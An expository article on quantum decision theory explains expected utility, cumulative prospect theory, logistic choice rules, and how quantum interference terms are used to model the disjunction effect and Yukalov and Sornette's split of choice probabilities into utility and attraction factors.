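# Quantum prospect theory: interference in human choice, and why it is predicted to fade at extreme probabilities

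## What do expected utility and prospect theory say about risky choices?

Quantum decision theory is a mathematical theory of human choice that borrows its probability rules from quantum mechanics. The physicists Vyacheslav Yukalov and Didier Sornette have developed it since 2008. They use the mathematics as a tool, without assuming that the brain is a quantum object. In their theory, the chance that a person picks an option is the sum of a classical part and an interference part. The classical part depends on what the option is worth to that person. The interference part can raise or lower the chance and has no counterpart in ordinary probability. "Quantum prospect theory" is a loose name for the version that takes its classical part from prospect theory, the account of risky choice that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. The interference part is meant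 to fix a problem in the older theories, so this section starts with those.

Suppose someone offers you either a 40% chance of 50 Swiss francs (CHF 50), with nothing otherwise, or CHF 20 for sure. Decision theorists call each option a prospect. A normative theory is about which one you ought to take, while a descriptive theory has to predict what people actually do, including how their choices shift when the 40% or the CHF 20 changes. Because people differ from each other and don't always repeat their own choices, a descriptive theory should also predict how often they take each option, which is called the choice probability. This differs from the outcome probability, which is the stated chance of a payoff within a gamble, here 40%.

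### Expected value and expected utility

The oldest answer is to compare expected values, weighting each payoff by its probability and adding up:

$$EV = \sum_i p_i x_i$$

The gamble has an expected value of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 0 = CHF 20, the same as the sure amount, so on this theory the two options are equally good. Most people don't treat them that way. Favre, Wittwer and colleagues (2016), in *Quantum decision theory in simple risky choices*, analysed 5,400 choices of this kind, 200 from each of 27 people, with varying chances of winning CHF 50 and varying sure amounts. In the 224 choices where the two options had equal or nearly equal expected values, participants took the gamble only about 21% of the time.

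Expected utility theory explains this by replacing money with its usefulness to the person, $u(x)$:

$$EU = \sum_i p_i\, u(x_i)$$

Daniel Bernoulli proposed expected utility in 1738, using the logarithm of wealth as the utility. A rise from 1 to 4 million then adds 1.39 units of utility, and a rise from 4 to 7 million adds only 0.56. Any utility function that flattens like this produces risk aversion. With a square-root utility, applied for simplicity to the winnings alone, a 40% chance of CHF 50 has an expected utility of 0.4 × √50 ≈ 2.8, while a sure CHF 20 has a utility of √20 ≈ 4.5. A person with that utility would swap the gamble for as little as CHF 8. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern later derived the formula from axioms of rational preference, and for decades economists used it both to prescribe how people should choose and to describe how they do.

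### Two rules about events nobody has resolved yet

Many decisions depend on an event whose result the chooser does not know, and two classical rules constrain what may happen then.

The law of total probability is plain arithmetic. For an event $E$ and a choice $A$,

$$P(A) = P(E)\,P(A \mid E) + P(\text{not } E)\,P(A \mid \text{not } E)$$

If a gambler wins a first bet half the time, and accepts a second bet 70% of the time after a win and 60% of the time after a loss, then the gambler accepts 65% of second bets overall. Whatever the chance of winning the first bet (the event probability), the overall acceptance rate must lie between 60% and 70%. This is undisputed when the gambler knows the first result before deciding. Applying it to a gambler who has not yet heard the result requires a psychological assumption, which could be false, that the gambler's behaviour is then a blend of how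 they behave after a known win and after a known loss.

The sure-thing principle, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954, is the rule that someone who would prefer the CHF 20 if tomorrow turns out dry, and also if it turns out wet, should take it without waiting for the forecast. In its stricter form, which decision theorists also call independence, if two prospects pay the same amount when some event happens, the size of that amount should not affect the choice between them. Expected utility always obeys the principle because the shared payoff adds the same term to both sums, and the terms cancel.

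People do not reliably obey expected utility theory. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave 156 money managers two choices with dollar payoffs that depended on how far the Dow Jones index would move by the next day's close.

| | Rise below 30 points | Rise of 30 to 35 | Rise above 35 | Share choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem I, first option | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 68% |
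| Problem I, second option | 25,000 | 0 | 75,000 | 32% |
| Problem II, first option | 0 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 23% |
| Problem II, second option | 0 | 0 | 75,000 | 77% |

The two problems differ only in the first column of payoffs, which is the same for both options within each problem. By the sure-thing principle, a manager who takes the first option in Problem I should also take it in Problem II. Yet 53% of the managers took the first option in Problem I and the second in Problem II. This is a variant of the Allais paradox that uses market movements instead of stated odds. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because a majority switched in the same direction.

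### Cumulative prospect theory

Most later work uses the version of prospect theory in Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 paper. In this version, people first frame a problem, deciding among other things what counts as a gain and what counts as a loss, and then value the framed options. Tversky and Kahneman offered no formal theory of framing, so their formulas cover only valuation.

Valuation starts from a reference point, usually the status quo, and payoffs count as changes from it. For an amount of money $y$, the value function gives

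$$v(\text{gain of } y) = y^{\alpha}, \qquad v(\text{loss of } y) = -\lambda\, y^{\beta}$$

Exponents below 1 make the curve flatten in both directions, so the step from 10 to 20 matters more than the step from 110 to 120. The factor $\lambda$ measures loss aversion. In an experiment with 25 graduate students, Tversky and Kahneman estimated median values of 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for $\lambda$, so a loss hurts a bit more than twice as much as an equal gain pleases. Loss aversion also appears directly in the students' answers, as the median student wanted a possible gain of 61 dollars to accept an even chance of losing 25 dollars.

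The second ingredient is the weighting function, which turns an outcome probability $p$ into a decision weight $w(p)$. Tversky and Kahneman used

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

with a median $\gamma$ of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. The curve has an inverted S shape: it lies above the true probability when $p$ is small and below it when $p$ is moderate or large. They found it a reasonable approximation between probabilities of 0.05 and 0.95, and were less confident about the endpoints. Prelec (1998), in *The Probability Weighting Function*, derived a rival form from axioms about preferences:

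$$w(p) = \exp\left(-\delta\,(-\ln p)^{\gamma}\right)$$

Again $\gamma$ controls the curvature, but its values are not comparable with those in Tversky and Kahneman's formula. At $\gamma = 1$ and $\delta = 1$ the weight equals the probability, and as $\gamma$ falls towards zero the curve flattens everywhere except near the ends. With $\delta = 1$, the curve always crosses the diagonal at $1/e$, about 0.37. Raising $\delta$ lowers the whole curve. In practice the two forms give similar weights. For a 10% chance, Tversky and Kahneman's function with $\gamma = 0.61$ gives 0.19 and Prelec's with $\gamma = 0.65$ gives 0.18. For a 90% chance, they give 0.71 and 0.79. Prelec's axioms also have some direct support. In *An experimental test of reduction invariance*, Aydogan, Bleichrodt and Gao (2016) tested a condition on gambles within gambles that characterises his family of curves, and their data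 agreed with it.

With the 1992 median parameters, $v(50) = 50^{0.88} \approx 31.3$ and $w(0.4) \approx 0.37$, so the opening gamble has a value of about 11.6. The sure CHF 20 has a higher value, $20^{0.88} \approx 14.0$, so prospect theory predicts that a person with these parameters will choose it. The gamble is as good as a sure payment of roughly CHF 16, about CHF 4 less than its expected value. A little over CHF 2 of that difference comes from the curvature of the value function, and the rest comes from the underweighting of the 40% probability.

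Gambles with more payoffs need one more rule, which makes the theory "cumulative". The 1979 version weighted each outcome's probability separately, which could make a worse gamble look far better. For example, ten separate 1% chances of slightly under 100 dollars would carry a total weight of about 0.55, against 0.19 for a single 10% chance of the full 100. The 1992 version ranks the outcomes instead. The weight of a gain is $w$(chance of doing at least this well) minus $w$(chance of doing strictly better). Losses are weighted the same way, starting from the worst.

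Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the theory with a die roll. You receive the number of dollars shown if it is even and pay that number if it is odd. The 6 gets a weight of $w(1/6) \approx 0.24$, the 4 gets $w(1/3) - w(1/6) \approx 0.10$ and the 2 gets $w(1/2) - w(1/3) \approx 0.08$. With the median parameters, the weighted values of the gains add up to about 1.6. Those of the losses add up to about −3.1, because loss aversion multiplies the value of each loss by 2.25. The total is about −1.4, so a person with these parameters would turn down the game even though it pays 50 cents on average.

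Together the value and weighting functions produce what Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern. The median student in their experiment valued a 5% chance of winning 100 dollars at 14 dollars, well above its expected value, and a 95% chance at only 78. Risk attitudes reversed for losses: a 5% chance of losing 100 dollars was as bad as a certain loss of 8, and a 95% chance was only as bad as a certain loss of 84. The full pattern appeared in 22 of the 25 students.

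The shape of the curves has held up better than the parameter estimates. In *Cumulative Prospect Theory's Functional Menagerie*, Stott (2006) collected earlier estimates of the exponent for gains, which ranged from 0.21 to 0.89, and estimated 0.19 from his own sample of 96 people. His participants also had a nearly straight weighting function. Stakes, incentives and question sets differ between studies, and a change in one fitted parameter can offset a change in another, so neither the exponent of 0.88 nor the loss-aversion coefficient of 2.25 should be treated as universal.

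### People change their answers

The theories described so far are deterministic, so once the parameters are fixed, a person who takes the CHF 20 today will take it again next month. Real people don't behave like this. Stott reproduces data from one participant in a 1951 experiment by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, who repeatedly offered a one-in-three chance of winning some cents against a two-in-three chance of losing 5. The participant always refused when the prize was 5 or 7 cents and always accepted when it was 16 cents. Between 7 and 16 cents, the acceptance rate rose smoothly with the prize.

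Stott also lists eight later studies in which people chose between the same pair of gambles twice. The share of reversed choices ranged from 12% to 33%. In John Hey and Chris Orme's experiment, 80 people answered the same 100 questions twice, about a week apart. They reversed about 25% of their choices on average, but some people never reversed and others did so half the time.

*Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (Kovalenko, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) used the answers of 142 people to 91 pairs of gambles, given twice about two weeks apart. The first fit of quantum decision theory to individual choices used these data. The average person reversed slightly more than 29% of their choices, but the majority favourite changed in only 4 of the 91 pairs.

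They then asked whether a fixed choice probability could explain both facts. If everyone picks the more popular gamble with probability $p$, independently on each occasion, a reversal happens with probability

$$P(\text{reversal}) = 2p(1-p)$$

That is 50% for an evenly split pair and 18% for a pair where 90% choose the same gamble. The formula has no free parameters and follows the data fairly well, but it predicts too many reversals, especially for evenly split pairs, probably because people differ. If half the group always chose one gamble and half always chose the other, $p$ would be 0.5 and nobody would reverse. The curve matched the data after allowing for two groups, about three quarters who lean towards the majority choice and a quarter who do not.

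Kovalenko and colleagues take this as support for the view that choice is probabilistic by nature. I think this goes further than the result allows, because a person with definite preferences who makes independent errors at a constant rate would produce the same $2p(1-p)$.

### From values to choice probabilities

To predict frequencies, a deterministic theory needs a rule that converts differences in value into choice probabilities. The usual one is the logistic rule. If $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the values of the two options, then

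$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\varphi (U_B - U_A)}}$$

When the two options have equal value, the probability of choosing $A$ is 50%. As the value of $A$ increases relative to the other option's, this probability rises towards 1 along an S-shaped curve. The parameter $\varphi$ sets how steep the curve is. At $\varphi = 0$ the person chooses at random, and at very large $\varphi$ they almost always choose the better option, as in the deterministic theory. Cumulative prospect theory combined with this rule is called logit-CPT.

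Kovalenko and colleagues fitted logit-CPT to the whole group and estimated 0.73 for the exponent, 0.65 and 0.88 for Prelec's $\gamma$ and $\delta$, and 0.30 for $\varphi$. With those numbers, the gamble for CHF 50 is worth about 7.6 and the sure CHF 20 about 8.9, so the predicted probability of taking the gamble is $1/(1 + e^{0.30 \times 1.34})$, or roughly 40%. That is well above the 21% in the Swiss data, but the parameters come from other people facing other gambles, so the gap doesn't test the model.

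Another choice rule, the "trembling hand", gives every question the same error rate. It fails because people waver between a 40% chance of £40 and a 50% chance of £30, but hardly at all between a 5% chance of £40 and a 95% chance of £30. A rule from the psychologist Duncan Luce uses the ratio of the two values instead of their difference. Stott fitted 256 combinations of value function, weighting function and choice rule to his participants' answers. The best combination was a power value function, Prelec's one-parameter weighting function and the logistic rule. Other combinations that used Luce's rule came close behind, and the ranking of any one component depended on what Stott paired it with.

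Quantum models address two gaps in these theories, one of which concerns unresolved events. Cumulative prospect theory can accommodate the money managers' switch, because removing a payoff from a certain prospect reduces decision weight more than removing it from an uncertain one. The disjunction effect is harder to explain. In it, people make the same choice whether they know an event happened or know it did not, but choose differently when they do not know. If the choice probability under ignorance falls outside the range between the two informed probabilities, no weighted average of them can produce it. Kovalenko and colleagues argue that extensions of utility theory cannot in general account for such cases. They favor quantum models, and their claim depends on how reliable the experiments are.

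The other gap is how to interpret $\varphi$. Logit-CPT is usually interpreted as saying that a person has a definite preference and that the logistic rule describes the mistakes they make in acting on it. The theory of value doesn't determine the size or form of these mistakes, and combining the same core theory with different error rules can lead to opposite predictions. Some classical models already avoid this problem by letting preferences vary between occasions. Quantum decision theory instead treats the choice probability as the basic quantity. Since reversal rates alone cannot distinguish inherently random choice from error, the case for this approach has to rest on predicting choice probabilities that the logistic rule gets wrong.

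## How can quantum probability change the predicted chance of a choice?

Quantum probability can reproduce the disjunction effect, in which, for example, a gambler accepts a second bet less often before hearing the result of the first than after either a known win or a known loss. It adds numbers called amplitudes for the two cases, whereas classical probability adds their chances. The amplitudes can partly cancel, and squaring their total gives the chance of accepting.

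### States, amplitudes and measurement

The gambler's state can be drawn as an arrow of length 1 on a graph with two perpendicular axes, labelled "won" and "lost". The arrow starts where the axes cross. Its coordinate along each axis is the amplitude for that answer, and the square of the amplitude is the answer's probability. An arrow with coordinates 0.837 and 0.548 gives a 70% chance that the gambler, if asked to guess, answers "won" and a 30% chance of "lost". The two squares add up to one by Pythagoras's theorem, because the arrow has length 1.

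An arrow that points between the axes is a superposition. It represents a gambler who has no settled belief, rather than one who privately believes something an observer doesn't know. A question or a piece of news forces the gambler to settle on a belief. That event is a measurement, and it moves the arrow onto one of the axes. If someone repeats the question straight away, the gambler is certain to give the same answer.

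For a single question, this method makes the same predictions as an ordinary list of probabilities, as Zwirn (2024) shows in *Quantum Decision Theory*. The predictions can differ when a second question has its own axes. If the axes for "accept" and "decline" are drawn on the same sheet, turned by 45 degrees, the arrow's coordinate is (0.837 + 0.548)/√2 ≈ 0.98 along "accept" and (0.837 − 0.548)/√2 ≈ 0.20 along "decline". A gambler who goes straight to the second bet therefore accepts it 0.98² ≈ 96% of the time. If the gambler first has to guess the result of the first bet, the arrow moves to the "won" or "lost" axis. Both are 45 degrees from "accept", so the acceptance rate falls to 50%. Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, use these numbers for two abstract questions and take the example from a textbook by Jerome Busemeyer and Peter Bruza.

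Psychologists call two such questions incompatible, and physicists say the measurements do not commute. When measurements commute, asking one question first makes no difference to the other, and *Coupling quantum-like cognition with the neuronal networks within generalized probability theory* (2024) confirms that interference is then zero.

In the full theory, an amplitude is a complex number, which has a size and an angle called its phase. Squaring the size of a single amplitude discards the phase, so phases matter only when amplitudes are added.

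### The double slit

Physicists encountered this rule in experiments with particles. The chapter *Quantum Behavior* in The Feynman Lectures on Physics describes an idealised version. A gun sprays bullets at a wall with two holes, and a detector behind the wall counts arrivals at each point. The count with both holes open equals the sum of the counts through each hole. This does not hold for electrons. At some points, many electrons arrive when one hole is shut but very few when both are open. The correct count comes from giving each hole an amplitude, adding the two amplitudes and squaring the size of the total.

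With a lamp near the holes, each electron scatters a flash of light at one hole or the other, never both, and the counts from the two holes add up as they do for bullets. If the lamp is so dim that some electrons pass unseen, only those electrons show interference.

### The two-path formula

Let $B$ be the event that the gambler won the first bet, and $A$ the choice to accept the second. There are two paths to acceptance, one through a win and one through a loss. For a single path the quantum and classical answers agree, so the path through $B$ has probability $P(B)P(A \mid B)$. Its amplitude must therefore have the size

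$$a = \sqrt{P(B)\,P(A \mid B)}$$

and some phase $\theta_1$. The path through a loss has the size

$$b = \sqrt{P(\text{not } B)\,P(A \mid \text{not } B)}$$

and a phase $\theta_2$. If nothing has settled which path applies, the amplitudes add before anyone squares them:

$$P(A) = \left| a e^{i\theta_1} + b e^{i\theta_2} \right|^2$$

Here $e^{i\theta}$ is the standard notation for a complex number of size 1 and phase $\theta$. To square the size of a complex number, multiply it by a copy with the phases reversed. This gives four products:

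$$P(A) = a^2 + b^2 + ab\left(e^{i(\theta_1 - \theta_2)} + e^{-i(\theta_1 - \theta_2)}\right)$$

The bracket equals $2\cos(\theta_1 - \theta_2)$. Writing $\theta$ for the difference between the phases and putting the probabilities back in,

$$P(A) = P(B)P(A \mid B) + P(\text{not } B)P(A \mid \text{not } B) + 2\sqrt{P(B)P(A \mid B)\,P(\text{not } B)P(A \mid \text{not } B)}\,\cos\theta$$

The first two terms are the law of total probability, and the last is the interference term. It is positive when $\theta$ is below 90 degrees, zero at 90, and negative between 90 and 180. Moreira and Wichert (2014) show in *Interference Effects in Quantum Belief Networks* that with more than two cases, every pair of cases contributes an interference term.

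Suppose a gambler wins the first bet half the time, and accepts a second bet 60% of the time after a known win and 50% of the time after a known loss. If the first result is unknown, classical probability predicts an acceptance rate of 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55. Quantum probability adds an interference term of 2√(0.30 × 0.25) cos θ, or 0.548 cos θ. If cos θ is −0.3, the term is −0.164 and the predicted rate drops to about 0.39, which is lower than the rate after either a known win or a known loss.

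The gambler must either accept or decline, so the chance of declining must rise by as much as the chance of accepting falls. Declining also has two paths, with probabilities 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and its own angle.

| | Accept | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| Classical probability | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Size of the interference term when cos θ = 1 | 0.548 | 0.447 |
| cos θ | −0.30 | +0.37 |
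| θ | 107° | 68° |
| Interference term | −0.164 | +0.164 |
| Quantum probability | 0.386 | 0.614 |

The angles for accepting and declining therefore constrain each other. The interference term for declining cannot exceed 0.447, so the cosine for accepting has to lie between −0.82 and +0.82. A cosine of 1 would give an acceptance probability of 1.098. Moreira and Wichert deal with totals above one by rescaling the results, but rescaling can remove the effect of interference. With a cosine of −0.3 for both accepting and declining, the raw values are 0.386 and 0.316, and dividing by their sum brings the acceptance rate back to 0.55. For this reason, Yukalov and Sornette, in *Decision Theory with Prospect Interference and Entanglement* (2011), require the two interference terms to be opposite. Without that condition, they argue, the equations are incomplete and cannot explain why acting becomes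 less likely and staying passive more likely.

The invented gambler's acceptance rates also cannot be drawn on the flat sheet of paper. The "accept" arrow there has length 1, and the squares of its coordinates along "won" and "lost" are the two informed acceptance rates, so these rates must add up to one. The gambler's add up to 1.1. When the rates do add up to one, the two interference terms have the same maximum size, and their cosines must be exact opposites. Khrennikov (2007), in *A model of quantum-like decision-making with applications to psychology and cognitive science*, points out that the rates in real data on unresolved events also fail to add up to one. He handles such data with a more general kind of measurement, while other models add dimensions.

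### Which classical assumption fails?

The classical calculation for electrons wrongly assumes that each one goes through hole 1 or hole 2 when nothing records its route. For the gambler, it similarly assumes that anyone who has not heard the result already thinks and chooses either like a person who knows they won or like a person who knows they lost. In logical terms, it splits "accepts" into "accepts and won" or "accepts and lost", a step that logicians call the distributive rule. *Quantum Circuit Components for Cognitive Decision-Making* (2023) traces the extra term to the failure of this rule.

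The superposition describes the gambler's state of mind, not the bet. The coin has already landed, and the gambler has either won or lost. Khrennikov makes the same point about gambling experiments, where an ordinary random device produces the wins and losses. Whether people "violate" the law of total probability therefore depends on what $B$ means. If $B$ is the actual result, an uninformed gambler's choice cannot depend on it, and the law holds trivially whatever the acceptance rate. Nasu and Maruyama (2026), in *Modeling the Disjunction Effect within Classical Probability*, credit this objection to Gelastopoulos and Le Mens. Choices conflict with the law only when $B$ is what the gambler expects and the modeller treats expecting a win as knowing about one.

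Nasu and Maruyama then drop that second step. In their model, people differ in how strongly they expect one case, and those with mixed expectations can choose at a different rate. Suppose 10% of uninformed gamblers feel certain they won, 10% feel certain they lost, and the other 80% are unsure and accept only 35% of the time. The overall rate is 0.10 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.80 × 0.35 = 0.39, the same as in the quantum example, but without interference. Nasu and Maruyama prove that a model of this type can match any three rates strictly between zero and one, including every such set that the quantum model can produce. The rate among unsure people is as adjustable as the angle in the quantum model, so fitting the rates does not by itself support either model.

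Tull and Ozawa reach a similar conclusion for questions asked in sequence. Interference rules out classical models in which answering a question leaves the person's state unchanged, but not those in which answering changes it. In their simplest example, a hidden state is either yes or no. Answering question A reveals the state and leaves it unchanged, while answering question B reveals the state and then flips it. Asking B first changes the answer to A, although every step is deterministic.

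### Why the term disappears when B is resolved

Once the gambler hears that they won, the arrow lies along the "won" axis and the path through a loss has zero amplitude. This makes the product under the square root zero, so the interference term is zero whatever the angle, and the acceptance rate is 60%. If half of a large group hears that they won and the other half hears that they lost, the group accepts 55% of the time, as in the classical calculation. The interference term also shrinks as $P(B)$ approaches zero or one, even when the gambler doesn't know the result.

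Zwirn proposes an experiment modeled on the double-slit experiment, using the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays. One group answers a question that sorts people into altruistic and selfish, and then plays. A second, identical group plays straight away. In Zwirn's model, the question destroys the interference, so the groups can cooperate at different rates. He concedes that a classical model could explain a difference if the question changed people, but he finds this unsatisfactory because he thinks preferences should be more robust than that. This argument is weak, since answering the question changes the person's state in his model too. A difference between the groups would show that the question affects cooperation, but it wouldn't rule out a classical explanation.

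### The angle as a free parameter

Nothing in the derivation gives the value of θ. The three acceptance rates and the event probability determine it after the fact, through

$$\cos\theta = \frac{P(A) - P(B)P(A \mid B) - P(\text{not } B)P(A \mid \text{not } B)}{2\sqrt{P(B)P(A \mid B)\,P(\text{not } B)P(A \mid \text{not } B)}}$$

For the invented gambler, any uninformed acceptance rate from 10.3% to 99.7% fits some permitted angle, so a model with a freely chosen angle would fail only if almost nobody or almost everybody accepted. Khrennikov says that a decision maker who knows the other probabilities but not the phases cannot predict the choice. He suggests that people hold a probability distribution over the angle and update it with experience. If that distribution is uniform, the cosine averages to zero and the prediction returns to 0.55, so any interference comes from experience.

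*Modeling Human Decision-making* (2018), an overview of the Brussels approach developed by Diederik Aerts and his colleagues, gives an angle of 141.76 degrees for an experiment with two-stage gambles. Its cosine is about −0.79, which means strong cancellation. But the angle is derived from the same choices that it accounts for. Although Blutner and beim Graben favour quantum models, they warn in *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) that extra parameters of this kind can be fitted to data without explaining the data. The problem grows with the size of the model. Moreira and Wichert count $2^N$ angles to tune in a network of $N$ yes-or-no variables, so ten variables would need 1,024.

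In *Conditions for Quantum Interference in Cognitive Sciences*, Yukalov and Sornette (2013) mainly criticize the rest of the field for lacking a general theory that determines in advance when interference can occur and makes numerical predictions without fitted parameters. This standard is fair, and it also applies to their own theory.

### No quantum brain required

Tull and Ozawa distinguish quantum-like models from "quantum brain" hypotheses, which hold that quantum physics matters to how the brain works. They note that a quantum-like description might emerge from an underlying classical system such as a neural network. Blutner and beim Graben describe one way this could happen. If a measurement is too coarse to distinguish some states of a classical system, the system can appear to have incompatible properties. Brain recordings such as electroencephalography are coarse in this sense.

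Some researchers also make claims about the brain itself. Khrennikov conjectures that brains evolved the ability to represent probabilities as complex amplitudes and calculate with them. This is a claim about how the brain processes information, and a brain that works by classical physics could do it. *From Classical Rationality to Contextual Reasoning* (Bagarello, Gargano and Khrennikova, 2025) cites work according to which a neuron can be firing and not firing at once, which is a claim about the physical state of neurons. Choice frequencies cannot test this physical claim, because many different mechanisms could produce the same frequencies.

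### The main families

Niels Bohr suggested in the 1930s that deliberation between possible actions might resemble interference between quantum states. Several groups have since built models on that idea, but disagree about what the arrow represents and what sets the angle.

Jerome Busemeyer, Peter Bruza and the psychologist Emmanuel Pothos concentrate on incompatible questions and on how a state of mind changes over time. In Pothos and Busemeyer's model of the prisoner's dilemma, the state has four coordinates, one for each combination of the opponent's expected move and the player's own move. It evolves under an equation like the one physicists use for quantum systems, with parameters for the payoffs and for the tendency to align beliefs and actions. The interference results from that evolution, so modellers don't choose its angle directly, but they still have to set the parameters.

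Treating questions as incompatible also explains why their order can affect the answers. In a poll about Bill Clinton and Al Gore that Tull and Ozawa cite, 49% of people answered yes to both questions when Clinton's came first, against 56% when Gore's did. Incompatibility also predicts that someone who answers question A, then an incompatible question B, and then A again should sometimes change their answer to A. Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested this prediction with 325 people and 12 sets of issues, and the results supported it. Tull and Ozawa note that the standard measurements fail when people reliably repeat their first answer but order still matters. *Application of Theory of Quantum Instruments to Psychology* uses a broader class of measurements to model both effects together.

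Khrennikov starts from the probabilities instead of the quantum state. His algorithm takes the informed rates, the uninformed rate and the event probability, and constructs amplitudes that reproduce them. His approach treats context, meaning the surrounding conditions, as the basic notion. For data that would need a cosine larger than 1, he uses a separate "hyperbolic" form of interference.

Aerts, the physicist Sandro Sozzo and their colleagues assign the quantum state to the situation a person is deciding about, and treat the person as the measuring context. In their Brussels model, "A or B" is a superposition of A and B that takes on a meaning of its own. In *A Proposal to Extend Expected Utility in a Quantum Probabilistic Framework*, Aerts, Haven and Sozzo (2016) apply this approach to the Ellsberg paradox, in which people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds. They acknowledge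 that, unlike Savage, they did not derive their framework from axioms about preferences.

Pierfrancesco La Mura's projective expected utility starts from axioms and keeps the structure of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, but describes a gamble by a state vector instead of a list of probabilities. The utility of the gamble then includes cross terms between its outcomes. Interference therefore changes the value of an option, whereas in the two-path formula it changes how often people choose the option. *Quantum-like model of subjective expected utility* (Basieva, Pothos and colleagues, 2018) also includes interference in the comparison of gambles, so a person can prefer the gamble with the lower expected utility, depending on the sign of cos θ.

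Zwirn proposes that preferences themselves are indeterminate until a person chooses, and he uses this to explain framing. In an experiment by Dean Pruitt, people cooperated much more often when he presented the same prisoner's dilemma as a choice between keeping 1 for oneself and giving 3 to the other player. In Zwirn's model, each presentation is a measurement with its own axes, so different presentations move the same initial state to different places before the choice. The model also implies that a choice repeated immediately is certain to come out the same. The reversals that Kovalenko and colleagues observed after two weeks do not contradict this, since other decisions could have moved the state in between. However, the model does not predict how often such reversals should occur.

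Yukalov and Sornette define interference for whole prospects. It can occur only when a choice involves unresolved alternatives, and it is zero for a simple event. They require the interference terms of all the options to sum to zero, and they estimate the average size of these terms without fitting an angle.

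## What does quantum decision theory claim about human choice?

Quantum decision theory extends the two-path formula from gamblers awaiting the result of a first bet to anyone who hesitates before choosing. A choice between a gamble and a sure amount has no earlier result, so Yukalov and Sornette treat the hesitation itself as the unresolved event. Interference can then occur in almost any decision, and the theory needs rules for its size and for which option it favours.

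### The option and the hesitation

An experimenter can see which option a person chooses. In the example of a 40% chance of CHF 50 against a sure CHF 20, the person takes either the gamble ($A_1$) or the sure amount ($A_2$). Yukalov and Sornette call the deliberation before this choice an "inconclusive event", $B$, because nobody records its result. *Inconclusive quantum measurements and decisions under uncertainty* (Yukalov and Sornette, 2016) compares the deliberation with a particle's unobserved passage through the double slit.

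Favre and colleagues give the inconclusive event two possible modes. In mode $B_1$, the person is confident of having understood the question and believes that the experimenter will play out the gamble as announced. In mode $B_2$, the person doubts this. The experimenter never learns which mode applied, and the person may not decide between them either. In this theory, a prospect is an option together with the hesitation around it. The prospect $\pi_1$ therefore means taking the gamble with mixed feelings about the set-up, and $\pi_2$ means taking the sure amount with mixed feelings about the set-up.

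The unresolved event can also be more tangible, such as a choice between two friends. In an example from *Decision Theory with Prospect Interference and Entanglement*, a person makes that choice before deciding whether to get rich by working hard or by becoming a gangster. In the two-stage bet, an experimenter can determine the classical part of the formula by telling gamblers the first result and measuring how often they then accept the second bet. A private doubt is much harder to control from outside, so for ordinary gambles the classical part has to be determined another way.

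### Splitting the choice probability

The person's state is an arrow with four coordinates, one for each combination of option and mode:

$$|\psi\rangle = \alpha_{11}|A_1B_1\rangle + \alpha_{12}|A_1B_2\rangle + \alpha_{21}|A_2B_1\rangle + \alpha_{22}|A_2B_2\rangle$$

The symbol $|A_1B_1\rangle$ stands for the axis "takes the gamble and trusts the set-up", and $\alpha_{11}$ is the amplitude along it. The amplitudes differ between people and drift over time within one person. The theory explains changes in a person's answers by this drift.

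Each prospect has an arrow of its own, called the prospect state, which lies only along the axes of its option:

$$|\pi_1\rangle = \gamma_{11}|A_1B_1\rangle + \gamma_{12}|A_1B_2\rangle, \qquad |\pi_2\rangle = \gamma_{21}|A_2B_1\rangle + \gamma_{22}|A_2B_2\rangle$$

Choosing the gamble means moving from $|\psi\rangle$ to $|\pi_1\rangle$. To find how likely this move is, quantum theory multiplies the matching coordinates of the two arrows, adds the products and squares the size of the total. The gamble has two matching coordinates, so there are two paths to it. If $a$ and $b$ are the sizes of the two products and $\theta_1$ is the angle between them, the result is

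$$R_1 = a^2 + b^2 + 2ab\cos\theta_1 = C_1 + I_1$$

This is the two-path formula again, with trust and doubt in place of a win and a loss. $C_1 = a^2 + b^2$ is the classical part and $I_1$ is the interference. The same steps for the sure amount give $R_2 = C_2 + I_2$.

$R_1$ and $R_2$ need not add up to one, because the arrow could also move to states that match neither answer, such as a mixture of taking the gamble and taking the sure amount. Since the experiment allows only two answers, Favre and colleagues divide by the total, $P = R_1 + R_2$:

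$$p(\pi_j) = \frac{C_j}{P} + \frac{I_j}{P} = f(\pi_j) + q(\pi_j)$$

Here $f$ is the utility factor and $q$ the attraction factor. The two choice probabilities now add up to one by construction. Yukalov and Sornette also require the two utility factors to add up to one, because $f$ should be an ordinary probability whenever interference vanishes. If both sums equal one, the attraction factors must cancel:

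$$q(\pi_1) + q(\pi_2) = 0$$

This is the alternation law. For example, suppose the squared path sizes are 0.30 and 0.20 for the gamble, and 0.25 and 0.25 for the sure amount. With cosines of −0.51 and +0.50, the interference terms are −0.25 and +0.25, and $P$ is 1. Both utility factors are 0.5, and the person takes the gamble 25% of the time. With a cosine of −0.5 for both options, which the law excludes, $P$ falls to 0.505 and the utility factors are 0.99 each, so they cannot be the probabilities of two exclusive options. Quantum probability permits both sets of angles, so the alternation law is an extra condition on the amplitudes.

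Yukalov and Sornette (2014), in *Manipulating decision making of typical agents*, count the split $p = f + q$ as a strength of the quantum approach. They argue that anyone who simply postulated the split would also have to postulate the properties of $f$ and $q$. The split does follow from the quantum formula, but the requirement that the utility factors sum to one is a postulate, and the alternation law depends on it.

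Favre and colleagues use a single arrow to keep the derivation simple. In *Quantum probability and quantum decision making*, Yukalov and Sornette (2016) consider this strictly incorrect because no decision maker is isolated. Even someone in a locked room remembers other people and expects to meet them again. The paper therefore describes the decision maker with a statistical operator, a grid of numbers that can represent a blend of states. Its diagonal entries determine $f$, and its off-diagonal entries determine $q$. If the off-diagonal entries shrink, interference fades. Physicists call this decoherence, and Yukalov and Sornette expect it to happen as people gather information.

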